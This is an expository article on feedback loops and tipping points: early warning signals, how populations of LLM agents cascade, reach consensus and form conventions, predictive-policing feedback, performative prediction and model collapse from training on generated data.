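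In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) simulated networks approaching a tipping point. In their examples with weakening links, the raw spread of values across the network's members fell as the tipping point approached. As a partial remedy, they subtracted each member's average, measured when the system was far from tipping, from its current value. The spread of these differences rose ever more steeply in at least 85% of 40 networks in eight of ten scenarios, and in at least 60% in the other two. The signal stayed strong with up to 80% of the members missing from the data.

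So a platform might need only a sample of its users. It would still need a baseline from a safe period, and a new AI product may not have had such a period. The spread also won't reveal a swing that moves everyone together, because it leaves the differences between accounts unchanged. In the example of the music service whose songs all raised one another's scores, the strongest loop produced this kind of swing.

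### Signals that stay hidden

Most real measurements mix the part of a system that is approaching a tipping point with parts that aren't. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) show in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* that the measured variance is the sum of the two contributions, and only the one from the part approaching the tipping point grows.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when variance rises 50% above its starting value. If it measures only the part of the system that is losing stability, the alarm comes with 44% of the distance to the tipping point left. If it also picks up unrelated fluctuations that start with ten times that part's variance, the total variance has to rise from 11 to 16.5, so that part's variance must grow from 1 to 6.5. Because that part's variance is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance, the alarm then comes with only 2.4% of the distance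 left. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal doesn't rule out an approaching transition. Anyone who ignores the unrelated fluctuations will also think the tipping point is further away than it is.

Honeybee hives show how these difficulties add up, and researchers can observe both colonies that collapse and colonies that survive. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first checked that models of a colony have a tipping point that should produce the signals. In simulations, they found significant signals only after about 1,600 days of data. A one-year record gave no lasting signal, however often they sampled it.

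Proverbio and colleagues then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had a mite infestation and collapsed, and beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but also in the surviving ones. The researchers measured how well these signals separated the two groups by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive gets a stronger signal than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

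| Signal | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.19 under pure guessing, so none of these figures is clearly different from 0.5. The signals may still have modest predictive skill, but the study shows that a signal can behave as the theory predicts without being much help to a beekeeper. Temperature was also a poor stand-in for colony strength, since it sometimes held steady while the number of bees fell. Tweet counts could fail as a stand-in for public opinion in the same way.

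### When no warning is expected

A large enough shock can push a system from one resting level to another while a is still well below 1. Nothing changes before the shock, so no warning sign appears. Persistent strong noise can also push the system to another level by chance. Guttal and colleagues simulated a market in which traders switch between optimism and pessimism by copying one another, which creates an amplifying loop. In 5,000 runs, they found no consistent trend in any of the signals before abrupt price changes.

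Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up. A forum might recruit enough moderators if its traffic doubles over a year, but not if it doubles in a week. The fast rise may tip it into a state where spam drives out the volunteers. The resting level never lost its stability, so recovery from small disturbances needn't slow down beforehand. If a developer updates the model behind thousands of agents overnight, the whole population may cross a threshold between two readings.

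When one system tips, it can force rapid change on another. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) model a slow system whose tipping drives a faster one over its own threshold. Warnings for the faster system typically appear only while the slower one is tipping, even if the change that tipped the slower one was gradual.

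A system that is already past its threshold may look calm for a long time. For example, x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)² + ε has a resting level only if ε is zero or negative. At ε = 0.001, x moves slowly past zero for about 100 rounds before it shoots up. A monitor that starts during those rounds has missed the approach to the threshold and has no earlier period to compare with. The delay can also help, because a system can cross a threshold without tipping if conditions turn back soon enough, as Du Plessis and colleagues note.

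Sharp thresholds, like the one in the hiring example, give no warning either. Overcorrection is worse, because it can produce a reassuring signal. In the example of the moderators with week-old reports, the swings stop fading once k, the fraction of the gap they correct, reaches 1. With random noise each week, the autocorrelation from one week to the next is 1/(1+k). As k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the autocorrelation falls from 0.67 to 0.53, which looks like a faster recovery, while the variance triples from 2.4 to 7.3 times that of the noise. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a model with a single lag can't represent the approach to this kind of oscillation. An analyst would have to fit at least two lags to see it.

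### Choosing cases after the fact

Many tests of warning signals start from famous collapses and look for signals before them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a criminal case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968. The prosecution argued that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description, and the lower courts concluded that the defendant, who did match, was very unlikely to be innocent. But in a large city several innocent people may match. Similarly, a signal that appears before most collapses may also appear in many systems that never collapse.

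Selecting records because they ended in collapse is even more misleading if some of the collapses happened by chance. A system that has not lost stability can move from one resting level to another only through an unusual run of disturbances in the same direction, and such a run raises the variance near the end of the record. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up, extends the point to any large deviation, whether or not the system ends up in a new state. Someone who collects only records that end in a large swing will therefore find "warnings" even where none were possible.

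The remedy is to also run the detector on records that didn't end in collapse. The honeybee study did this with its five healthy hives, and Guttal and colleagues did it by scanning the whole century. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, recommends plotting the share of events a detector catches against its false alarm rate. They found that reliable detection from summary statistics can be difficult even when the system fits the theory.

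### How many alarms are right?

Ashwin and colleagues, and Du Plessis and colleagues, judge detectors by whether a system tips within a fixed time, because an alarm without a deadline can never be wrong. Suppose that 2% of monitored systems tip within a year, and that a detector catches 80% of those and gives false alarms for 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, the detector flags 16 of the 20 that tip and 98 of the 980 that don't. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are right.

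Published tests can make it hard to see how many alarms would be false when tipping is rare. Ashwin and colleagues, for example, evaluate their detector on 100 simulated runs that tip and 100 that don't. This is a fair way to compare detectors by AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of runs that tip. But if half of the systems tip, 89% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be correct. At a 2% base rate, that detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%, without missing any more events, for half of its alarms to be correct.

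Whether 14% is high enough to justify a response depends on the response's drawbacks. If a response would reliably prevent the collapse, it is worth making whenever its drawbacks are less than about a seventh as bad as the collapse. Du Plessis and colleagues add that if a response had no drawbacks, nobody would need a warning, because people could take the precaution all the time.

Responses also make a detector's record harder to judge. If an alarm in 2013 had led California to promote vaccination, and uptake had then recovered, the alarm would have been counted as false.

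## Can tests of single AI agents predict what a crowd of them will do?

Warning signs in a system's record appear only once the system is running. Researchers can test LLM agents, programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions, before anyone deploys them. They can ask an agent the same question hundreds of times, then change one detail and ask again. This gives the agent's response function, which is the probability that it acts, given what it sees others doing.

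Safety evaluations almost always describe one agent responding on its own, according to City St George's, a London university whose researchers study groups of agents. These evaluations rarely vary what the agent sees others doing, even though a feedback loop's gain depends on this.

### Predicting how far a post spreads

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a political post. The agents run on mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt describes a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It includes the text of the post, the number of accounts the user follows (k), and how many of those accounts support the post (m). The agent answers yes or no. Baumann and Starnini asked 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, and took the share of yes answers as f(m, k), with a standard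 error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

They then simulated networks of 1,000 agents in which a few randomly chosen agents start by sharing the post. An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares, so its overall probability of sharing rises. For example, an agent with a 20% probability of sharing at each of three chances has an overall probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

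The response function gives the loop gain almost directly. If each agent has three contacts and sharers are still rare, an agent that got the post from one contact can pass it to the other two. Each of them shares with probability f(1, 3), so the gain is 2·f(1, 3).

| Post | f(1, 3) | Gain if everyone has three contacts | Initial posters needed on a network with hubs (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
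| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.02 | 0.04 | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.23 | 0.46 | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.20 | 0.40 | 6.1% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 0.82 | 1.64 | 4.4% |

The last column gives the share of agents that must initially post for the post to reach at least half of the network. To predict this share, Baumann and Starnini use f to calculate how many agents would share in response to the initial posters, feed that number back in, and repeat until it settles. On this network, which has a few very well-connected hubs, the predicted shares for the four posts ranged from 4.4% to 13.3%, and the shares in the full simulations ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%. On a more even network with about five contacts per agent, the predicted range was 5.8% to 21.1% and the simulated range was 5.9% to 20.6%.

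The gun post also shows why the initial gain isn't enough to predict a cascade. On the sparsest network, where agents have two contacts on average, the gain measured with a single post is only 0.79, which suggests the cascade will fade. Yet when 1.6% of agents posted at the start, the post reached about 73% of the network. As sharers accumulate, more agents see a second one, and the gain rises to 1.

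The close match between prediction and simulation is less impressive than it looks, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents have no memory and receive only the post, m and k, so f describes them completely. Seeing what goes wrong when a test leaves something out is more informative.

### Why a percentage isn't enough

Whether an agent shares a post depends on both how many of its contacts have shared it and how many contacts the agent has. When 20% of its contacts share a post, an agent with 10 contacts almost never shares it (the probability is at most 0.01), while an agent with 100 contacts shares it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The number of sharers needed to make an agent more likely than not to share is about six for an agent with 20 contacts and about 12 to 18 for one with 152.

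A test that records only percentages has to average over different agents. On the network with hubs, most agents have three to five contacts. Baumann and Starnini's simplest average gives each number of contacts the same weight, however many agents have it, so the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts make up 94% of the average. The averaged agent then shares about as readily as a hub, and the predicted cascade takes off when 1% of agents or fewer are posting.

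A better average weights each number of contacts by how many agents have it, which cuts the typical error in the predicted cascade size from 14% of the network to 9%. But no average removes the error, and its direction can change. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the simplest average fails to predict the large cascade.

Tests in one large group do even worse in nearly every case. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to everyone. This predicts that every post takes off with 0.5% of agents posting if the response depends on the percentage of contacts who share, and almost no spread if it depends on the number who share.

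Measuring every case takes about two million queries per post, and that number grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Precision matters most, and is hardest to get, near the tipping point, where the loop multiplies any small error in f by roughly 1/(1−g), just as it multiplies a steady push.

### Why agents reach a consensus when β exceeds 1

A simpler case is a group in which every agent sees everyone's opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a list of the others with their opinions, which were meaningless labels such as "k" and "z", and asked each agent which opinion it wanted to support. Let m be the lead of the first opinion, so that m = 0.2 means a split of 60 to 40. For nine of the ten models they tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

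P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random.

If all the agents respond to a lead of m, the new lead is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). As before, the lead stays constant only where the graph of the new lead against the current one meets the diagonal. The curve passes through zero with slope β and flattens towards the ends.

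If β is below 1, the curve starts out flatter than the diagonal and never meets it again, so every lead shrinks. At β = 0.8, a lead of 0.10 becomes 0.080 and then 0.064. If β is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the diagonal and crosses it again further out. At β = 1.5, a lead of 0.10 grows to 0.149, then 0.220, and settles at 0.86, a split of 93 to 7. Chance decides which side wins. β is therefore the loop gain near an even split.

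A β just above 1 produces a lasting majority but not unanimity. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls to one when β is half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues find the same condition for full agreement.

### Is there a largest group that can agree?

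For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues therefore calculated a critical group size, beyond which full agreement would take impractically long. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes.

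*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) traces the limit to how well a model reads a long list. All the models tested followed a majority of 75 to 25 at any group size, and failures occurred only with narrow majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, β no longer fell with group size. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed even narrow majorities at every size, so they have no critical group size.

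But GPT-4o seems able to count. De Marzo and colleagues found that models did about equally well at simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list, and Itkin reports that GPT-4o's performance didn't decline with length when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. More likely, GPT-4o can find the majority but doesn't do so reliably when the prompt asks for its own opinion. Itkin also puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900, not 80. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because Itkin's critical size is the point where β falls below 1 and even a lasting majority disappears.

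Either way, a group's size is not a reliable safeguard against its agents moving together, because a developer could remove that protection by upgrading the model or by showing a tally instead of a list. Group size can still matter when agents see totals. Baumann and Starnini's prompt gives the totals, and their agents still respond differently to 2 of 10 than to 20 of 100.

Agreement can also be harmful. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later preprints suggesting that following the majority can lead models to wrong answers and unsafe values.

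### Conventions and committed minorities

In many groups, agents interact in pairs and never see a count of the group's choices. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random in groups of 24. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a list of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt included its last five encounters but didn't mention a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models, the whole group used the same name by about round 15. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer.

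The groups also favoured some names that individual agents didn't. With only the names Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter. This is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, so a test of agents without any history would have found no bias. By the third encounter, it picked M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how the model responded to past failures. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the names in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each extra use of M then made further matches on M more likely, which amplified the small advantage.

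More thorough tests of single agents can find it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely an agent was to choose each name, given every possible memory. There are 1,365 possible memories when agents choose between two names and remember up to five encounters. Simulations based on these probabilities closely matched groups of real LLM agents, and could include far more agents.

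They also showed that a small trial group can be misleading. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", "African" won 60% of the time in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100, and always in groups of 1,000. For some pairs, the preference reversed as the group grew. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

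Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily committed agents, which always used the other name, could overturn an established convention. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. The share also depended on which name the group already used, because a group is easier to move towards a name it favours. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

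The position of committed agents in a network also affects how many are needed to tip it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates the measured agents on networks of 10,000. On the most uneven network, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. For most models, the networks were easier to tip than fully mixed groups, where any agent can meet any other, so tests in such groups can make a convention look safer than it is.

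These percentages also depend on how long the test runs. For most models, Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 rounds for a convention to flip. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simpler agents without language models and let the committed ones move around. In many of their set-ups, the whole population switched if the simulation ran long enough. A small minority that fails in a short test may therefore succeed in a system that runs for months.

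Networks may matter less when the choice isn't arbitrary. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested beliefs about factual claims in simulated groups of up to 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity didn't explain the outcome, and groups running on four of the eight models became confident of false claims. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that the network affected how fast agents agreed, but the topic and the model's own leanings largely determined what they agreed on. A leaning that all agents share moves them in the same direction whatever their connections, like the steady outside push u in the linear equation. So a test should measure both an agent's leaning and how strongly it responds to others.

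### When many agents carry the information of a few

If agents copy a few sources, adding more agents doesn't make the group's judgment more reliable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, measure this with an effective sample size: the number of independent, equally weighted opinions that would give an estimate of the same precision. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the weights of the agents' original opinions in the final estimate, it is

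1/(q₁² + q₂² + …)

With 1,000 equal weights, this gives 1,000. If two agents each have half the weight, it gives 2, even if another million agents repeat their views.

Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that if attention is narrow enough and nearly every agent attends most to the same one, the effective sample size stays small however large the group is. Wide attention helps, but its full benefit requires every agent to have the same number of contacts. If 990 agents have 5 contacts each and 10 agents have 500 each, the paper's formula for very wide attention makes the 1,000 agents equivalent to only about 39 independent ones.

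They also propose a remedy that reduces a source's weight whenever it gets more than its share of attention. This removes the herding in the simplified model, and it restored much of the lost accuracy in tests with LLM agents. The researchers' software decides which messages each agent sees, so attention here is partly a design choice that a developer could adjust without retraining the model.

### Memory, tools and mixed models

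Real agents remember far more than five encounters. With ten names instead of two, even five remembered encounters allow about ten billion histories, and free text allows vastly more. Nobody can measure a response to each history, but many of them may not matter. Itkin gave a DeepSeek model controlled histories and found that past encounters together had about 47% as much weight as the current one, and that nearly all of this weight came from the most recent few. If other models are similar, a short summary of the past might be enough.

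There is some evidence that more complex groups still follow simple rules. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups of 32 agents with different personas or expertise, which exchanged written arguments for eight rounds. A model in which each agent's opinion depends on its own leaning and on pressure from its contacts predicted how opinions would change on new questions and in new kinds of network. But they estimated the leanings and pressures from changes observed inside groups, so their result suggests that such groups are predictable, not that tests of isolated agents are enough to predict them.

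Tools raise a different problem. An agent that can buy, publish or edit files changes what other agents see next, so the loop gain depends on the surroundings as well as the agent. Itkin, for example, measured how LLM agents trade but couldn't reproduce realistic price swings without also assuming how strongly trades move prices. None of the experiments on sharing, majorities or conventions gave agents tools like these.

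Most of these experiments also used one model at a time. Baumann and Starnini note that a mixed population needs a separate response function for each model. If agents respond differently to different models, the test must also vary which model they are responding to. Each new model version would need fresh measurements, because the size of the critical minority in Ashery and colleagues' experiments varied greatly even between versions of Llama.

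The tests that need the fewest queries work when all the agents respond to the same overall figure, such as a site-wide ranking. Itkin finds that simple substitutes for the agents, each built from a few hundred to a few thousand queries, predict the group's behaviour better as the group grows, because individual differences average out. If agents respond to their own neighbours or communities instead, much of the error remains however large the group becomes.

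### Groups that include people

People can't give 200 independent answers to the same question, because they remember, get bored and guess what the experimenter wants. Records of past behavior are an imperfect substitute, and they show different patterns. Baumann and Starnini cite one study in which the share of contacts that led people to adopt Skype didn't depend on how many contacts they had, and others in which well-connected Twitter users were less likely to pass on any given message.

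LLM agents aren't a reliable stand-in for people either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human discussion groups with agents that started from the participants' original answers. After seeing the outcomes, Shao ran two checks to compare people and agents on more equal terms. In these checks, the agents reached full consensus about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. A company that used agents to simulate its customers might expect far more agreement than it would get.

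Measurements of the agents still narrow the problem in a mixed group. Suppose that everyone sees the same tally and treats human and AI opinions alike. If a share s of the group consists of agents, the gain near an even split is

s·β(agents) + (1−s)·β(people)

Suppose tests show that β is 2 for the agents, while the best estimate for people is between 0.3 and 0.7. The gain then reaches 1 when the agents' share of the group reaches a threshold somewhere between 23% and 41%. More queries to the agents won't narrow that range, but an experiment that randomly varies the tally people see could.

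## What happens when a model is retrained on data it helped to create?

The agents in these tests followed the same rules throughout. Many deployed systems change over time because their developers retrain them on data that earlier versions helped to create. A model's error can then alter the data, which can preserve or enlarge the error in later versions.

### Patrols and crime records

The standard example is predictive policing, in which patrols produce the records that direct later patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), by Ensign and colleagues, models this with an urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and blue for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the district it stands for. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

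Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its days in A and 11% of its days in B. While the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are blue, which matches B's share of the crime. But as blue balls accumulate, B gets more patrols. Once 60% of the balls in the urn are blue, 62.3% of new balls are blue, and the record keeps shifting toward B. In the long run, B's share of the record approaches 100%, although B has only 10% more crime than A.

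With crime rates this close, the urn takes a very long time to reach its long-run result. The ratio of blue balls to red doubles only when the number of blue balls has grown about 2,000-fold. Early luck can matter more than the difference in crime. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the districts have exactly equal crime, B's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A department that sends every patrol to the top-ranked district would lock in the ranking much sooner, because no new crime would be recorded in the other district.

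To correct for this, the police draw a second ball whenever a patrol finds a crime, and record the crime only if the two colours differ. If p is the share of blue balls, the chance of adding a blue ball on a given day is p × 11% × (1−p), and the chance of adding a red one is (1−p) × 10% × p. Both contain p(1−p), so blue and red balls are added in the ratio 11 to 10 whatever is already in the urn, and B's share settles at 52.4%. The second draw discards a larger share of the crimes found in the district that gets more patrols, which cancels the effect of the extra patrols. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, on data from Oakland, California, and showed that correcting its inputs could prevent the runaway feedback.

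Crimes that residents report don't depend on where patrols go, so they also weaken the loop, but they don't remove the distortion. If reports match the true rates and there are as many of them as crimes found by patrols, B's share of the record settles at about 55%. If there are a fifth as many, it settles at about 63%. Neither remedy helps with a bias in what officers or residents count as crime.

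Evidence from real deployments is less direct. Baumann cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones, but a model trained once on skewed records would produce the same pattern without a feedback loop. Official records can't settle the question if they are biased, so Kristian Lum and a colleague tested PredPol's published algorithm on a synthetic population, according to the American Mathematical Society (AMS). To measure the loop in a working system, a police department could send a few patrols to random places and check whether the gap between their findings and the main record widens after each retraining.

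### When does repeated retraining settle?

A prediction can also change the outcome itself, as in the earlier loan example, where predicting a default made it more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They ask when a developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will reach a model that retraining no longer changes, which they call performatively stable. Their condition uses three quantities:

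- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the world moves. If the model's parameters change by 1, the data shift by at most ε, measured by the average distance the data points would have to travel.
- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss function curves upwards around its minimum.

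Suppose the parameters change by 1. The data then shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss at the old best model by at most βε. Retraining moves the parameters until the slope is zero again, and because the slope changes by at least γ per unit, they move by at most βε/γ. This is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. If it is below 1, or equivalently if

ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model. In words, the world must respond weakly enough, and the loss must have a sharp enough minimum, that each retraining moves the model less than the one before.

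The paper's coin-flip example, adapted here with invented numbers, illustrates the stable model. One group of borrowers would default 70% of the time if their bank made no predictions, and another group 30% of the time. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by a quarter of a point. For the riskier group, successive models predict 70%, 75%, 76.25% and so on, settling at 76.7%, which by then is the group's actual default rate. The model is perfectly calibrated, so auditors checking its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the loop has raised the group's default rate by 6.7 points.

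The stable model also doesn't have the smallest error. In this example, the error is smallest when the bank predicts 90% for the riskier group and 10% for the safer one, which moves the actual rates to 80% and 20%. Each prediction is ten points off, but the average squared error still falls from 0.179 to 0.170 because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. A bank that trained its model to minimise error after people respond would therefore have a reason to make risky borrowers riskier.

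If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does. In the simplest, everyone has outcome 0 if the model predicts at least ½, and outcome 1 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Something similar could happen if a traffic app sends all its users to whichever road it expects to be clear. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in outcomes are common wherever people act on a prediction only once it crosses a cut-off.

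The stability of retraining depends as much on the loss function as on the world's response. If the loss is a straight line, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny shift in the data can move it to the other end. Developers can add a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which increases γ. This makes retraining more stable but sacrifices some accuracy.

Developers choose β and γ when they choose a loss function, but they have to measure ε. Perdomo and colleagues test retraining with real credit data but simulate how applicants respond. There is evidence that some predictions affect outcomes. For example, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite work on how Zillow's house-price predictions influence sale prices. Finding out whether that influence is strong enough to destabilise retraining would take the kind of randomised predictions described earlier.

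### Why do rare cases vanish first?

Generative models can create their own training data outright, since people publish the models' output and developers collect it to train the next model. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline "model collapse". Models first lose rare cases and can eventually produce outputs that are nearly all alike.

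The main cause is sampling. If a model produces 1,000 examples, a case with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing, compared with 0.004% for a case with a probability of 1 in 100. A new model trained only on those examples gives any missing case a probability of zero, so the case never reappears. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Ten rolls contain no 2 about 16% of the time, and if the die is then reweighted to match those rolls, it will never land on 2 again.

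On average, each generation leaves every probability unchanged, so the loop gain is exactly 1. Random errors are neither amplified nor damped, so they accumulate until one case has all the probability. Models also introduce errors when they can't represent the data exactly or when training doesn't find the best fit, and these errors can speed up this process.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this kind of retraining with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. The ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

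### What changes if the real data are kept?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most such studies discard the old data in each round, whereas text on the internet accumulates. Earlier researchers had shown that, for a series of linear models, the error after n rounds is n times the first error if new data replace old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if all the data are kept, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first error.

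Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution shows why. Suppose we draw ten numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, estimate the mean and variance from them, and draw ten new numbers from the fitted distribution. The numbers in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance (the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by ten) is on average 90% of the variance of the distribution they came from. If we keep repeating this, using only the latest ten numbers each time, the average variance falls by 10% every round.

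If all the numbers are kept, the new batch makes up only 1/k of the data in round k. The average loss in that round is 1/(10k²), or 2.5% in the second round and 0.1% in the tenth. These losses shrink so quickly that their total stays below a fixed limit.

| Round | Average variance, latest batch only | Average variance, all batches kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 20 | 12% | 85% |
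| 50 | 0.5% | 85% |
| Eventually | 0% | 84% |

Dividing by nine instead of ten removes the average loss of variance, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero. The average variance across runs stays at 1 only because a few runs become extremely spread out, while a typical run has lost about 90% of its variance by round 20.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when they replaced the old data with each model's output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the old data. Having more data explained only part of the benefit. When they replaced the old stories with purely synthetic sets as large as the accumulated ones, performance still declined, but more slowly.

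Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

### How much AI text is there, and does it harm deployed models?

Estimates of how much of the web is AI text vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. After correcting for AI detectors' errors, it estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

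*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from the same archive in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 33%, so the level of AI authorship is less clear than the trend. Both groups used the detector Open Pangram, so much of the gap probably comes from how much AI editing they required before counting a page and from the corrections for detector errors.

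New web pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of it on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release, though Pew cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random sample. AI text also seems to be less varied than human text. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a study in which AI-written texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones.

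None of these figures measures the share of AI text in training data, because developers filter the archive before using it. A filter that favours well-connected or official sites would remove a lot of AI text even if it wasn't designed to. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, 27.5% of pages from the least central, and only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The web is also a milder case than the accumulation experiments, in which all new data were synthetic and made up 80% of the total by round five.

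It is unclear whether training on AI-generated text has harmed deployed models. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, describe research on the severity of collapse in language models as fragmented, and are building a common test. A consultant told Techopedia that there is no credible public evidence that AI content in training data has degraded GPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama. That is one person's opinion, and models could lose rare knowledge even as their average scores improve, because rare cases contribute little to an average. A more informative test would track how successive models perform on unusual human writing from before 2022.

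### Filters, outside data and the retraining interval

The reassuring result about accumulation depends on models sampling faithfully from what they have learned. In practice, a model's output is often more typical than its training data. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with a method that favours likely continuations, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when new data replaced old data, error rose faster if they made the models' choices less random. People also choose which output to publish, and chatbot users' ratings influence what later models learn.

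Suppose that a filter discards the roughly 5% of outputs that lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Even with unlimited data, so that sampling error plays no part, this removes 23% of the variance. Starting from a model fitted to real data, the filter has very different effects depending on what else is in the training set:

| Training data from round 2 onwards | Variance in round 20 | Eventual variance |
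|---|---|---|
| Latest filtered output only | 0.8% | 0% |
| All data so far, including the original real data | 55% | 0% |
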